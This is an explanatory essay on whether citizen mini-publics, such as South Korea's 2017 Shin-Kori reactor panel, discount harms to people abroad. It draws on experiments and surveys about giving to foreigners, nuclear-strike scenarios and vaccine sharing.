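# Whether deliberating citizens discount harms to people in other countries

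## What would it mean for a citizen panel to discount harm to foreigners?

In October 2017, 471 South Koreans met for three days in Cheonan to advise their president on two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to take the country out of nuclear power and had stopped work on both. Critics objected that the country had already spent $1.4 billion on them, so Moon's government handed the question to ordinary citizens, whom a commission picked by lot. Jung (2017), in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*, reported that 59.5 per cent voted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent to abandon them. The commission recommended finishing them, and Moon accepted.

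The site lies on the south-east coast, across the strait from Japan. Five months before the vote, The Japan Times (2017) had reported on a simulated accident at Kori-3, an older reactor next to the new ones. Kang, Alemayehu and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of a Hypothetical Release of Cesium-137*, modelled a fire in the pool that holds Kori-3's used fuel and followed the fallout under twelve weather patterns from 2015. On average, 5.4 million people in South Korea would have to leave their homes. So would 7.9 million in Japan, 1.1 million in North Korea and 0.7 million in China. Nearly two thirds of the displaced, in other words, would live outside the country that had been getting the electricity. (The figures are for Kori-3, whose pool held more used fuel than that of any other pressurised-water reactor in the country. They don't describe the two new reactors, and Kang and colleagues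 gave no probability for such a fire.)

So the citizens in Cheonan were partly deciding about a risk to people who weren't represented on the panel. The vote doesn't show whether they gave an evacuated family in Fukuoka as much weight as one in Busan. The same question applies to any national panel that advises on an activity whose damage can cross borders, such as burning coal or, possibly, building advanced AI. To find out whether such panels neglect foreigners, and whether discussion reduces or worsens the neglect, researchers first need some agreement on what would count as neglect.

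### How the panels work

Such a body is generally called a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot and usually matched to the population, that learns about an issue, discusses it and reports its views. *Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion piece in Korea JoongAng Daily on the reactor decision, gives the usual case for mini-publics. It argues that the decision was partly about values, and that it is unclear whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone. It also argues that open meetings are no better, because they attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings. How much a foreigner's safety should count is also a question of values.

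Organisers often choose a citizen panel by drawing lots twice. Česnulaitytė's OECD chapter, *Models of representative deliberative processes*, describes a widely used version in which organisers send 10,000 to 20,000 invitation letters at random, then draw again among those who accept to form a group that roughly matches the population's demographic make-up. According to Participedia, an online archive of such exercises, the Korean commission surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were willing to take part, and drew 500 of them, balancing the group by sex, age and starting opinion on the reactors. Only registered Korean citizens could be drawn. People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't in ways that age and sex don't capture, possibly including how much they care about foreigners.

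According to Chwalisz's account for the OECD, the Korean panel was a Deliberative Poll, a design that James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in 1988. A few hundred people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. The Korean briefing was a 70-page sourcebook, with two chapters from the commission and one from each side of the dispute, plus eleven video lectures. In Cheonan, groups of nine or ten held four one-hour discussions, and after each one they sent one question to each side's speakers. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, found that about 130 members were undecided before the three days and about 13 afterwards.

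A citizens' assembly is smaller than a Deliberative Poll and takes much longer. In the OECD's 2020 data, the average assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, while the average Deliberative Poll had 226 people and met for 1.6 days. Assembly members hear from experts, interest groups and people the issue affects. They weigh the options, draft recommendations and vote on them, and the losing side often gets a minority report.

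Deliberative Polls and citizens' assemblies differ in how easily members can raise harm abroad. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers write the questions and count individual answers, so the result mostly leaves out any concern that no question covers. Assembly members write their own text and can often ask for more witnesses, so one persistent member could in principle get harm to neighbouring countries onto the agenda. Both kinds of panel work within a remit, which is the question and the limits that the organisers set.

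### The weight on foreign harm

Suppose a panel must approve or refuse an activity that benefits its own country and puts people elsewhere at risk. A simple rule for the decision is:

**Approve if B > H + w × F**

Here B is the benefit to the home country, H is the expected harm at home and F is the expected harm abroad, where "expected" means the size of the harm times its probability. All three must be in the same unit. The weight w is how much a harm abroad counts compared with the same harm at home. At w = 1 the two count equally, at w = 0 the panel ignores the foreign harm, and any w below 1 is a discount. "Discount" is used neutrally here, since philosophers disagree about whether some partiality towards compatriots is justified.

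If the unit is one person's risk of displacement, H is 5.4 million and F is 9.7 million in the Kori-3 simulation. A panel with w = 0 should approve if the benefit is worth more than sparing 5.4 million people that risk, while a panel with w = 1 should require a benefit worth more than sparing 15.1 million. Between those figures, the decision depends on w. If the benefit were worth sparing 10 million people the risk, the panel would approve at any w below about 0.47 and refuse above it.

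A vote to approve implies only that the voter's w is below (B − H)/F, where B, H and F are the voter's own estimates. Someone who thinks the benefit is huge and the harm slight will approve even at w = 1. Estimating a person's w takes a series of choices in which the foreign harm grows until they switch from yes to no. These weights belong to individual members rather than to the panel. If all 471 members agreed about B, H and F, a majority vote would follow the member with the median w.

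The choice of a common unit affects how much harm to foreigners counts. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, use a number similar to w in an economic model of carbon emissions. It lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the welfare of foreigners in a national government's calculations. They measure harm in welfare because losing a dollar hurts a poor person more. In their base case, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the home country's average income reduces welfare ten times as much as a dollar lost at home. A panel that sees foreign damage only as a sum of money can therefore undercount harm to poor foreigners even if none of its members discounts harm to foreigners.

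Some people will reject the rule outright. A panellist who thinks no country may ever impose such a risk on its neighbours isn't weighing F at all, so no value of w describes that view. Anthoff and Tol mention a climate version of this view, in which a strict duty not to damage others would mean cutting emissions to zero.

### Three sources of neglect

An outsider can infer at best an effective weight from a panel's decisions, meaning the w that would explain those decisions given the true size of the harms. This weight can be low because members care less about foreigners, or because members who care equally don't know about the harm abroad or underestimate it. A member with w = 1 who thinks the fallout over Japan would be a tenth of its true size votes the same way as a well-informed member with w = 0.1. Overestimating the fallout can instead hide a real discount. The remit, witnesses or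 agenda may also leave out the foreign harm, so that members never apply whatever weight they have.

A country's spending alone can't separate the first two. In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2005) calculated the value the United States places on the welfare of the poorest foreigners, as implied by how little it transfers to them, and found it could be as low as 1/2000 of the value of an American's welfare. But that figure is the concern for foreigners multiplied by the share of the money expected to reach them. It would be 1/2000 if the country valued a foreigner's welfare as much as an American's but expected 99.95 per cent of aid to be wasted, or if it expected all the aid to arrive but valued a foreigner's welfare at 1/2000 of an American's.

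For the third source, the clearest examples are instructions to officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* reports that US guidance from 2003 said analysis of new regulations should focus on domestic effects, not global ones. Argus Media reported a newer instruction that followed an order President Trump signed on returning to office in 2025. Under it, agencies required by law to analyze climate costs should address only domestic costs unless the law demands more. An analyst following that instruction would enter nothing for Bangladesh, even if she regarded a Bangladeshi life as equal to an American one. A panel's remit can likewise lead its members to leave out harm to foreigners that they consider just as important as harm at home.

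Witnesses also matter, and the Korean poll offers a small piece of evidence for this. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) sorted the panellists' written answers about what the government should do next. People and businesses near the plants came up 189 times, behind only nuclear power itself and renewable energy. This surprised Kim and Yim because the briefing material had barely mentioned compensating or relocating residents; one online lecture spent about five seconds on it. But just before the final survey, a speaker against the reactors described residents near another plant who had camped out in protest for years, asking to be moved. Kim and Yim attributed the answers to recency bias, the tendency to overweight whatever one heard last. They may be right, but people would also respond this way if they had just learned of a harm they would have cared about all along.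 There was no comparison group that missed the speech, so its effect is only a reasonable guess. The residents were also Korean, so the poll doesn't show whether a speech about people in Fukuoka would have had as much effect.

Each source of neglect needs a different test. To detect unequal concern, researchers can tell a random half of the members that the 7.9 million evacuees live in Japan and the other half that they live in Korean provinces, keeping the question and all other facts the same. If both halves believe what they read, a gap in approval is a discount. To detect ignorance, researchers can ask members how large they think the foreign harm is, then give a random half the best available estimate. If the informed half votes differently but still trades home harm against foreign harm at the same rate as the other half, the neglect came from a lack of knowledge. Anyone can partly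 check whether the agenda left out foreign harm by reading the remit, briefing papers, witness list and transcripts. A stronger test would run two panels from the same population, asking one whether a project is good for the country and the other whether it is acceptable given everyone it affects.

Identifying the source of a discount matters because a remedy for one source can be useless against another. Better briefing papers help members who don't know about the harm, but they do little for members who know the figures and don't much mind. Only argument or contact with the people at risk might change those members' views, and if the discount is justified, nothing needs to change. Briefing papers also don't help if the chair rules foreign harm out of order, in which case the panel needs to be asked a different question.

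The published record doesn't show which of these applied in Cheonan. Panellists rated the importance of six considerations, which Kim and colleagues list: safety, stability of energy supply, cost of supply, effects on regional and national industry, electricity rates, and the environment. None mentions people abroad, and the industry item is limited to South Korea. But a panellist could easily have counted harm to Japanese evacuees under "safety", which had the highest average rating, 6.7 out of 7. Safety was also a strong domestic concern at the time. The public worried about earthquakes, and four active fault lines lie within 40 kilometres of the site, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). The rating therefore doesn't show whether panellists were thinking only of Busan or of Fukuoka too.

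### Attitudes and weights

When support for helping other countries rises during a Deliberative Poll, it usually isn't safe to infer that w has risen, because participants may have changed their beliefs about the world instead. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) reports on a Deliberative Poll of 343 Americans in which support for more foreign aid rose from 20 to 53 per cent. The share who knew roughly how little of the federal budget goes to aid (less than 1 per cent) also rose, from 19 to 64 per cent. Someone who had thought that aid took up a large part of the budget could switch sides on learning the truth without caring about foreigners any more than before.

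Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked at 65 survey statements on which opinion had moved during Deliberative Polls in several countries. Opinion tended to become more cosmopolitan, with participants seeing issues across borders and favouring cooperation with other countries, but the strongest value-laden shifts were on statements of fact.

A control group of similar people who answer the same questions without deliberating can show that deliberation caused a shift, but not whether the shift was in w or in beliefs about F. A member's w could also double from 0.1 to 0.2 without changing any answers, if no question was near the point where that member would switch. An attitude item such as "we should do more for poor countries" doesn't state what the home country would give up. To measure w, a survey has to state what the home country gives up and what happens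 abroad, and vary both.

### Harming and declining to help

The rule above covers imposing harm. Governments also choose whether to help foreigners, and people may well give foreigners' welfare a different weight in those choices. Anthoff and Tol separate the two cases. Their altruistic government cares about any loss of welfare among foreigners, whatever the cause, but at a reduced weight, which they set at 0.1 in their calculations. Their "good neighbour" cares only about the damage it does to foreigners, but counts that damage in full. The good neighbour might send nothing after an earthquake in Japan and still refuse to build a reactor that threatens Japan.

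Anthoff and Tol calculated the carbon tax that each of these stances would justify, including one for a government that ignores foreigners and one for a government that must pay for all the damage it does abroad. With future welfare discounted at 1 per cent a year, the highest tax was up to 70 times the lowest. If South Korea likewise had to compensate Japan in full for any fallout, the cost would move from F to H, and the panel's w would hardly matter, except for losses that money can't compensate for.

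Evidence about generosity should therefore be applied cautiously to a reactor. The figure of 1/2000 comes from transfers that the United States chose not to make, so it would be a poor guide to how much radiation Americans would be willing to send into another country.

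## How much less do people give to foreigners and cooperate with them?

When researchers ask individuals to share money with foreigners, people in almost every country favour their compatriots, but usually by a moderate amount. US aid transfers could imply a far larger gap, with foreigners given 1/2000 of the weight of compatriots. None of the participants in the studies below had deliberated, so their answers provide a baseline for judging what a mini-public changes.

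### A cooperation game in 42 countries

Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, asked 18,411 people to play an online prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most together if both cooperate, but each earns more individually by holding back. Each player started with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes of the country's average wage, and chose how many to give to a partner, who received double that amount. If both gave everything, each ended with 20 units, and if both kept everything, each ended with 10. If only one gave everything and the other kept everything, the giver ended with nothing and the other with 30.

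Each player made 12 of these decisions, each with a new partner and without learning what the others had done. Four partners were compatriots, four came from other countries on a list of 16, and the nationality of the other four was not stated. For half of the decisions, players knew their choice would appear on a public website under a nickname.

On average, players gave away 41 per cent of their units. They gave compatriots slightly more than they gave other partners, by 0.22 standard deviations. Using the standard deviation of about 3.4 units from a pilot study, that gap would be roughly three quarters of a unit out of ten.

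The gap was small, but it was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries and in the same direction in the other three. It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, with Japan at 0.16, the United States at 0.23 and South Korea at 0.28. The gap varied much more among individuals than among countries, with a standard deviation of 1.25 within countries and 0.13 between them. Romano and colleagues tested whether the rule of law, government effectiveness, religiosity or exposure to disease predicted a country's gap, and none did.

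The public decisions tested whether people treat compatriots well to earn a good reputation among those who might return the favor. If so, the gap should appear mainly when others can see the decisions. Players gave slightly more to everybody in public, and the gap stayed about the same. But the decisions were only weakly public, because players were identified by a nickname of two letters and two numbers, whereas at a discussion table eight other citizens can see your face.

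The gap in this game is not a reliable measure of w. Players expected compatriots to give more, and this expectation was associated with a larger gap. Someone who likes to return favours will give more to a partner she expects to be generous, even if she cares equally about compatriots and foreigners. The comparison also groups foreigners with strangers of unstated nationality, some of whom players may have taken for compatriots. The use of hypothetical money for most players is less of a concern. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned some players to play for real money, and the gap was no different.

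### Splitting $1,000

A second task removes both self-interest and the hope of getting something back. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, added it to the 2020 Gallup World Poll, which interviewed nationally representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a local sum scaled to national income, and had to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country and the other a random stranger from anywhere in the world. Averaged across countries, respondents gave 37.5 per cent to the stranger from anywhere and the rest to the compatriot.

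Cappelen and colleagues also give a formula for turning a split into a weight. Suppose the giver multiplies each recipient's welfare by a weight and then makes the total as large as possible. If every doubling of the money adds the same amount of welfare, the best split is proportional to the weights, so:

**w = share to the foreigner ÷ share to the compatriot = 37.5 ÷ 62.5 = 0.6**

The 0.6 depends heavily on that assumption about welfare. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of the amount received, the same split would imply a w of 0.36. The formula also treats the gift as all the money the recipients have. If both already lived on $30,000 a year and the giver took that into account, the split would imply a w of about 0.99, because $250 more or less would barely change the value of another dollar to either of them. Probably few respondents reason like this. It seems more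 likely that they try to divide the money fairly, in which case 0.6 may describe only how people share a windfall.

Answers also vary widely around the average, which matters for a panel that votes. Respondents answered similar questions about splitting money between a stranger in their own country and a relative, friend, neighbour, or person of the same religion or ethnicity. Across all the questions, half of the decisions were equal splits and 15 per cent gave everything to the closer person. If answers about foreigners follow roughly the same pattern, the median respondent splits the money equally or almost equally, which means a w close to 1. Since the median member decides a majority vote, a panel drawn from this population could vote as if it had almost no discount, even though the average split implies a w of 0.6.

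Someone's country, age or sex is not much help in predicting how they will split the money. Country explains 8.4 per cent of the variation in the survey's combined score, which averages the splits at home and abroad. On that score, men gave the more distant person 2.1 percentage points less than women, people above their country's median age gave 1.9 points less than younger people, and religious people gave 1.2 points less than non-religious people. Graduates gave strangers more than non-graduates did in rich Western countries but tended to give less in poorer ones, so recruiting an educated panel wouldn't reliably raise w.

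Many people who favour those closer to them seem to think they're right to do so. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked what they would do if they did what was morally right. Across all the questions, this lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 points, from 63.4 per cent. Some respondents were also told that both recipients were equally good people, which made no clear difference. If people also think it's right to favour compatriots over foreigners, a panel that hopes to change w would have to give members reasons to change their minds, not just remind them of values they already hold.

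In 11 per cent of decisions, respondents gave the closer person less than half. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers were mix-ups, partly because the people who gave strangers the most in the task were less likely to report having helped a stranger in real life. They reversed the answers of 6.8 per cent of respondents, some of whom may have meant their original answers. But even if every reversal had moved a foreigner's share from 100 per cent to zero, the correction would have lowered the average by only about seven points, so foreigners would get less than half without it too.

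### Do the assumed incomes distort the measure?

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, argue that economic reasoning can look like favouritism in tasks like this one. They mainly criticise an earlier American version, from 2022, which told people to assume that both recipients had the same income. The same income buys more in Ethiopia than in the United States, and so does the same gift. A respondent told to picture a foreigner on an American income may think of someone in France or Canada rather than Uganda. People with equal incomes can also have very unequal savings. Finally, an income of $20,000 a year is near the bottom in the United States but near the top in Uganda, so a respondent might favour the American out of concern for the poor at home.

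Price differences could in principle explain the whole gap. If prices abroad were three fifths of American prices, an American who wanted both strangers to be able to buy the same amount would give 62.5 per cent to the compatriot and 37.5 per cent to the foreigner. Her w would be 1, but the formula would give 0.6.

The 60-country survey avoids part of this problem because its interviewers said "standard of living" instead of "income", which is close to the wording that Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne recommend. But the gift was still a sum of money, so the price problem remains. A given sum buys more in a poor country, so respondents who adjust for prices should give more to the compatriot if they live in a rich country and more to the foreigner if they live in a poor one. The foreigner's share should therefore fall as national income rises, but Cappelen and colleagues found no relation between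 the two (a correlation of −0.01).

Prices are therefore unlikely to produce most of the gap, although other differences between rich and poor countries could be masking the pattern. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne leave open whether better wording would change the results. Giving the two wordings to random halves of one sample would settle this fairly cheaply.

### What people say they support

People are much more favourable to foreigners when researchers ask about principles and policies. *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection* (Bai, Gauri and Fiske, 2021) surveyed 5,772 people in the United States, Guatemala, Colombia, Spain, the United Kingdom, Germany, China and Japan. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Five were about sharing benefits, for example whether citizens should accept a lower standard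 of living to make the world more equal. On these, 46 per cent of people averaged above the midpoint. The other four were mostly about harm, for example whether it is as bad when our forces accidentally kill foreign civilians as when foreign forces accidentally kill our civilians. On these, 95 per cent averaged above the midpoint.

Bai and colleagues conclude that people are parochial about benefits and cosmopolitan about harm. That may be right, and it would matter a lot for a panel judging a reactor. But three of the five benefit statements also mention a sacrifice, a lower standard of living at home, while none of the harm statements mention one. It is easy to agree that a foreign civilian's death is just as bad as a compatriot's when agreeing requires no sacrifice. The harm answers did correlate with some policy views, such as willingness to boycott companies that exploit lower safety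 standards abroad, but they don't show how much people would give up to prevent the harm.

The same research team also had participants divide a real dollar between Teach for All, an education charity that works worldwide, and its equivalent in their own country. Bai and colleagues put the usual share for international charities at 35.7 per cent, close to the 37.5 per cent in the 60-country survey.

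Support for costly policies is also high. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) described a scheme that would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell the permits and pay everyone in the world an equal cash share of the proceeds. They told respondents that typical people in their country would lose money, but 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of people in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom still supported it.

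Fabre and colleagues tested whether people's stated support was sincere. In one check, respondents said only how many policies on a list they supported, so nobody had to admit to opposing the scheme. A random half saw a list that included it. This method implied 62 per cent support, against 65 per cent in the direct question, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another check, respondents could sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state's office. European support fell by 7 points, to 69 per cent, and American support barely changed.

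Support dropped further when people considered arguments. In one American sample, it was 11 points lower among those who first read three arguments for the scheme and six against, a list Fabre and colleagues tilted to imitate a hostile campaign. But it was also 7 points lower among people who had to think of pros and cons themselves. Members of a mini-public hear arguments for days, so high support in a survey may not last through the process, even with balanced briefing.

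More recent surveys find similar majorities. According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), 73.5 per cent of respondents in nine rich countries backed giving 0.5 per cent of GDP in aid to governments in poor countries. Fewer, 59.5 per cent, would give 0.5 per cent of their own income ($250 a year for someone earning $50,000) if the same contribution from everyone in rich countries would end extreme poverty. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, asked people in eleven countries about an income tax on the world's richest 3 per cent to reduce poverty in poorer countries. The tax would start at 15 per cent on income above $80,000 a year and reach 45 per cent above $1 million. Among those who weren't indifferent, 64 per cent were in favour.

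People may be becoming less willing to contribute, however. Global Nation's *Global Solidarity in 2025* (2025) reports that willingness to pay for global challenges fell in every demographic group between 2024 and 2025, and fell most, by 13 per cent, among high-income households.

### How both can be true

A person can discount foreigners' welfare and still want to send them money, because poor foreigners need it more. In Anthoff and Tol's base case, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. If all the money arrives, a citizen with w = 0.6 should value a dollar sent to that person as highly as six dollars at home, and even someone with w = 0.11 should slightly favour the transfer. Support for redistribution therefore shows only that w is above some fairly low threshold. In the $1,000 task, both recipients have the same standard of living, so a preference for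 the one at home is closer to pure favouritism.

In surveys by Fabre and colleagues, respondents could promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to charity. Most groups were as willing to give to poor Africans as to poor compatriots; the exceptions were Americans who had voted for Trump or hadn't voted. Equal giving doesn't necessarily show equal concern, because if the Africans were much poorer, a donor with a w of 1 would have had reason to give them more.

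Who pays also matters. Many of the popular proposals tax millionaires, so most supporters would lose nothing. Respondents were more guarded about aid from ordinary government budgets. Although 62 per cent wanted their country to give more, only 17 per cent wanted this without conditions. Common conditions were that the money reaches people in need and that other rich countries also give more.

People can also favour helping foreigners without giving it priority. When Fabre asked people to divide the revenue of a global wealth tax among five uses, 87 per cent gave something to public services in low-income countries. The average share was 17.5 per cent, a little under the 20 per cent of an equal division. When some respondents named an important issue that public debate neglects, hardly any mentioned global inequality. A national panel could be full of people who would approve of protecting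 foreigners if asked, but might never bring it up themselves.

### From gifts to serious harm

If the 0.6 applied to the Kori-3 simulation, a panel would count the 9.7 million people displaced abroad as about 5.8 million. The panel would approve the activity only if the benefit was worth more than sparing 11.2 million people the risk.

The estimate of 0.6 from the $1,000 task may not carry over to decisions about harm, for two reasons that point in opposite directions. Both strangers in the task end up better off, and a giver who favours the compatriot doesn't obviously wrong anyone. Fallout sent across a border harms people, and the survey by Bai and colleagues suggests that people are much less willing to favour compatriots over foreigners when harm is involved. That would put w above 0.6. But respondents in the $1,000 task couldn't keep any of the money, whereas a panellist deciding about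 a reactor uses its electricity and may live near it, so her own interests are among those on the home side. In the donation experiment, people who could keep the dollar gave 19 percentage points less to the worldwide charity than people who couldn't. This kind of self-interest could make w look lower in a panel's decisions, even though it isn't a lower regard for foreigners.

The stakes in these experiments (25 minutes' wages, a dollar, a hypothetical $1,000) are also tiny compared with those in an evacuation. Romano and colleagues warn that a prisoner's dilemma may be poorly suited to studying the wish to harm outsiders, because players can only give or withhold. Bai and colleagues left real harm out of their experiments for ethical reasons. The nearest substitute for real harm is a hypothetical choice in which people weigh foreign lives against lives at home.

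## How do people trade foreign lives against the lives of compatriots?

Most surveys that set foreign lives against compatriots' lives are about war. They are an awkward guide to decisions about a reactor, because the people who would die usually live in a country that has attacked the respondent's own, which adds enmity. None of the respondents deliberated; they answered after reading a short news story, usually alone at a screen. But the stories specify what the home country would lose and how many people would die abroad, so an answer implies a rough value of w.

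### A nuclear strike on Iran

In the best-known experiment, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans today would accept another Hiroshima. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes the mock news story they showed to a representative sample in July 2015. Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to Tehran or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. The invasion would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. Depending on the version, the bombing would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians with a nuclear weapon, or 100,000 with conventional weapons.

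Sagan and Valentino later gave the main results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*: 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike that killed 100,000 to the invasion, and 67 per cent preferred the conventional strike. Preble (2017) notes in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that the strike that killed 2 million was the only one respondents liked less than the invasion.

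The figure that made the news was that 60 per cent of respondents in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* would approve of the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. Some of them would have chosen the invasion themselves but would back a president who ordered the strike, so preferences are a better guide to w than approval.

Suppose someone considers only the number of deaths and prefers a strike that saves S compatriots and kills F foreigners. Then w, the weight they give a foreign life relative to a compatriot's, must be below S/F. If the strike saves 20,000 soldiers and kills 100,000 civilians, w must be below 0.2.

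Two other studies varied the number of deaths. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) reused the Iran story with 2,957 Americans in 2024 and changed how many soldiers the ground war would kill. They recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from a paid online panel, so the sample isn't representative. Sagan and Valentino's earlier experiments, run in 2014 and described on OpenGlobalRights, were about a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. The army could shell it, killing 200 villagers, or send in soldiers on foot, in which case the villagers would be spared but American soldiers would die.

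| Experiment | Foreign civilians killed | US soldiers saved | Preferred the strike | Implies w below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran 2015, nuclear | 100,000 | 20,000 | 56% | 0.2 |
| Iran 2015, conventional | 100,000 | 20,000 | 67% | 0.2 |
| Iran 2024, nuclear | 100,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Iran 2024, nuclear | 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 35.9% | 0.02 |
| Afghanistan 2014, artillery | 200 | 5 | just under half | 0.025 |
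| Afghanistan 2014, artillery | 200 | 50 | nearly three quarters | 0.25 |

The last column gives roughly the median w where half of the respondents prefer the strike. The median is about 0.4 in the 2024 Iran survey and about 0.025 in the Afghan one. The samples and weapons differ, but a sixteenfold gap makes it hard to believe that Americans have one stable weight for foreign lives. Both figures are also below the 0.6 that the $1,000 task implied.

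Some respondents seem to reason in ratios. One person in the 2024 survey thought it acceptable to kill 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans, but not to kill 2 million. Others may have counted deaths that the story left out. An invasion of Iran would probably kill many Iranians too, and someone who assumed so could choose the bomb with a much higher w than the table suggests.

Americans aren't unusual in this. Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022). Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians and the British the least, with the French and Americans in between. In every country, a majority or near majority would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one, though support fell as civilian deaths rose.

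### How much of this is enmity?

Much of the support for a nuclear strike on Iran probably reflects motives other than saving American lives. In one version of their 2015 story, Sagan and Valentino added a peace deal under which Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would lose his political power but stay on as a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. Preble reports that 41.1 per cent chose the deal, while 40.3 per cent still chose the nuclear strike that killed 100,000 people. If the deal would have ended the war, the strike would have saved no additional Americans, so the choice can't be explained by giving Iranian lives a low weight, or even a weight of zero. Some respondents cited revenge, and one compared Iranians to cockroaches.

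Slovic and colleagues found something similar when their story said the ground war would cause political tension at home instead of soldiers' deaths. About one respondent in seven still chose the nuclear strike. Slovic and colleagues also listed eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty, and counted how many each respondent held. Among the least punitive third, only 29 per cent would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 40,000 soldiers, compared with 50 per cent of all respondents. The median w in that third must therefore be above 0.4.

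But hostility can't be the whole explanation. Women in the 2024 survey were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever the story mentioned soldiers' deaths, and less willing when it didn't. That looks more like a wish to protect Americans than to hurt Iranians.

*Weighing Lives in War* comes closer to separating the two motives because it varied the nationality of the bystanders whom an American operation in Afghanistan would kill. Respondents accepted the deaths of foreign civilians more readily than those of American civilians, and the deaths of Afghans more readily than those of people from a neutral country such as India. The difference between Afghans and Indians is presumably due to the conflict or to something else Americans feel about Afghans. Victims' sympathies also matter within one country, since respondents in the 2014 experiments were more willing to accept the deaths of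 villagers who supported the Taliban.

A single w may therefore not fit all foreigners. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) reports experiments in the United States and India in which people supported a nuclear attack by an ally as readily as one by their own government, but were less supportive of one by a country outside their alliances. The experiments varied the attacker but not the victims, so this is only indirect evidence. Still, a South Korean panel might well give different weights to evacuees in Japan and in North Korea.

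### Legal and moral reminders

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery thought that the 2015 survey had given its respondents too few options. According to UMass Amherst, they repeated the experiment in a study published in 2020 and added an open question about what the United States should do. Most people rejected both the bombing and the ground war, and wanted negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets instead. Over 80 per cent agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents who had to think about law and ethics before answering were much less likely to approve of striking the city.

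The two research teams disagree about how reassuring this is. Carpenter and Montgomery regard the original result as highly misleading. But a government at war may have only bad options, and some people still support the strike after a reminder. OpenGlobalRights cites work by Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace, who told Americans that drone strikes broke international law. Support fell by 6 to 8 per cent, but more than 40 per cent still approved. Schwartz lists other studies in which vivid details of civilian suffering, or cues from political leaders, lowered support for nuclear use, though none found anything close to an absolute refusal.

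*Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020) found that Americans understood their country's legal duties in war less well after a survey asked their preferences about war crimes. Telling people the results of earlier surveys could also increase support for such crimes.

For mini-publics, the open question may matter more than the reminders. A Deliberative Poll's fixed questionnaire is much like the original survey, whereas members of a citizens' assembly could add negotiation to the list themselves. *Weighing Lives in War* also gives some reason to think that argument could change how people weigh these lives, because many respondents valued compatriots' lives far above foreign ones even though they recognised that doing so was morally problematic. In the $1,000 task, by contrast, thinking about what was right barely changed how people divided the money.

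### Sharing vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic presented a choice about the lives of foreigners who were not enemies. By September 2021, the ten countries with the highest vaccination rates had each fully vaccinated at least 72 per cent of their people, while the ten with the lowest had each fully vaccinated less than 2 per cent. Rich countries were starting to offer boosters, and the World Health Organization asked them to wait until poorer countries had received first doses.

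That autumn, YouGov asked 2,019 German adults how they would prefer the doses to be used. *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 48 per cent would give priority to people in less developed countries and 33 per cent to boosters at home, while 19 per cent stated no preference. *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 10,000 Germans, a majority of whom opposed the unequal distribution of vaccines. Respondents would have paid about as much as the most generous countries were paying, though probably less than the world needed.

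People in other countries gave similar answers. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South*, a choice experiment in six European countries, found solid approval for a more equal distribution, especially among women and younger and better-educated people. Adults in China strongly supported sending vaccines abroad even before their own country had reached herd immunity, according to *Attitudes Toward the Global Allocation of Chinese COVID-19 Vaccines*. China had largely contained the virus at that point, so giving doses away may have seemed a small sacrifice.

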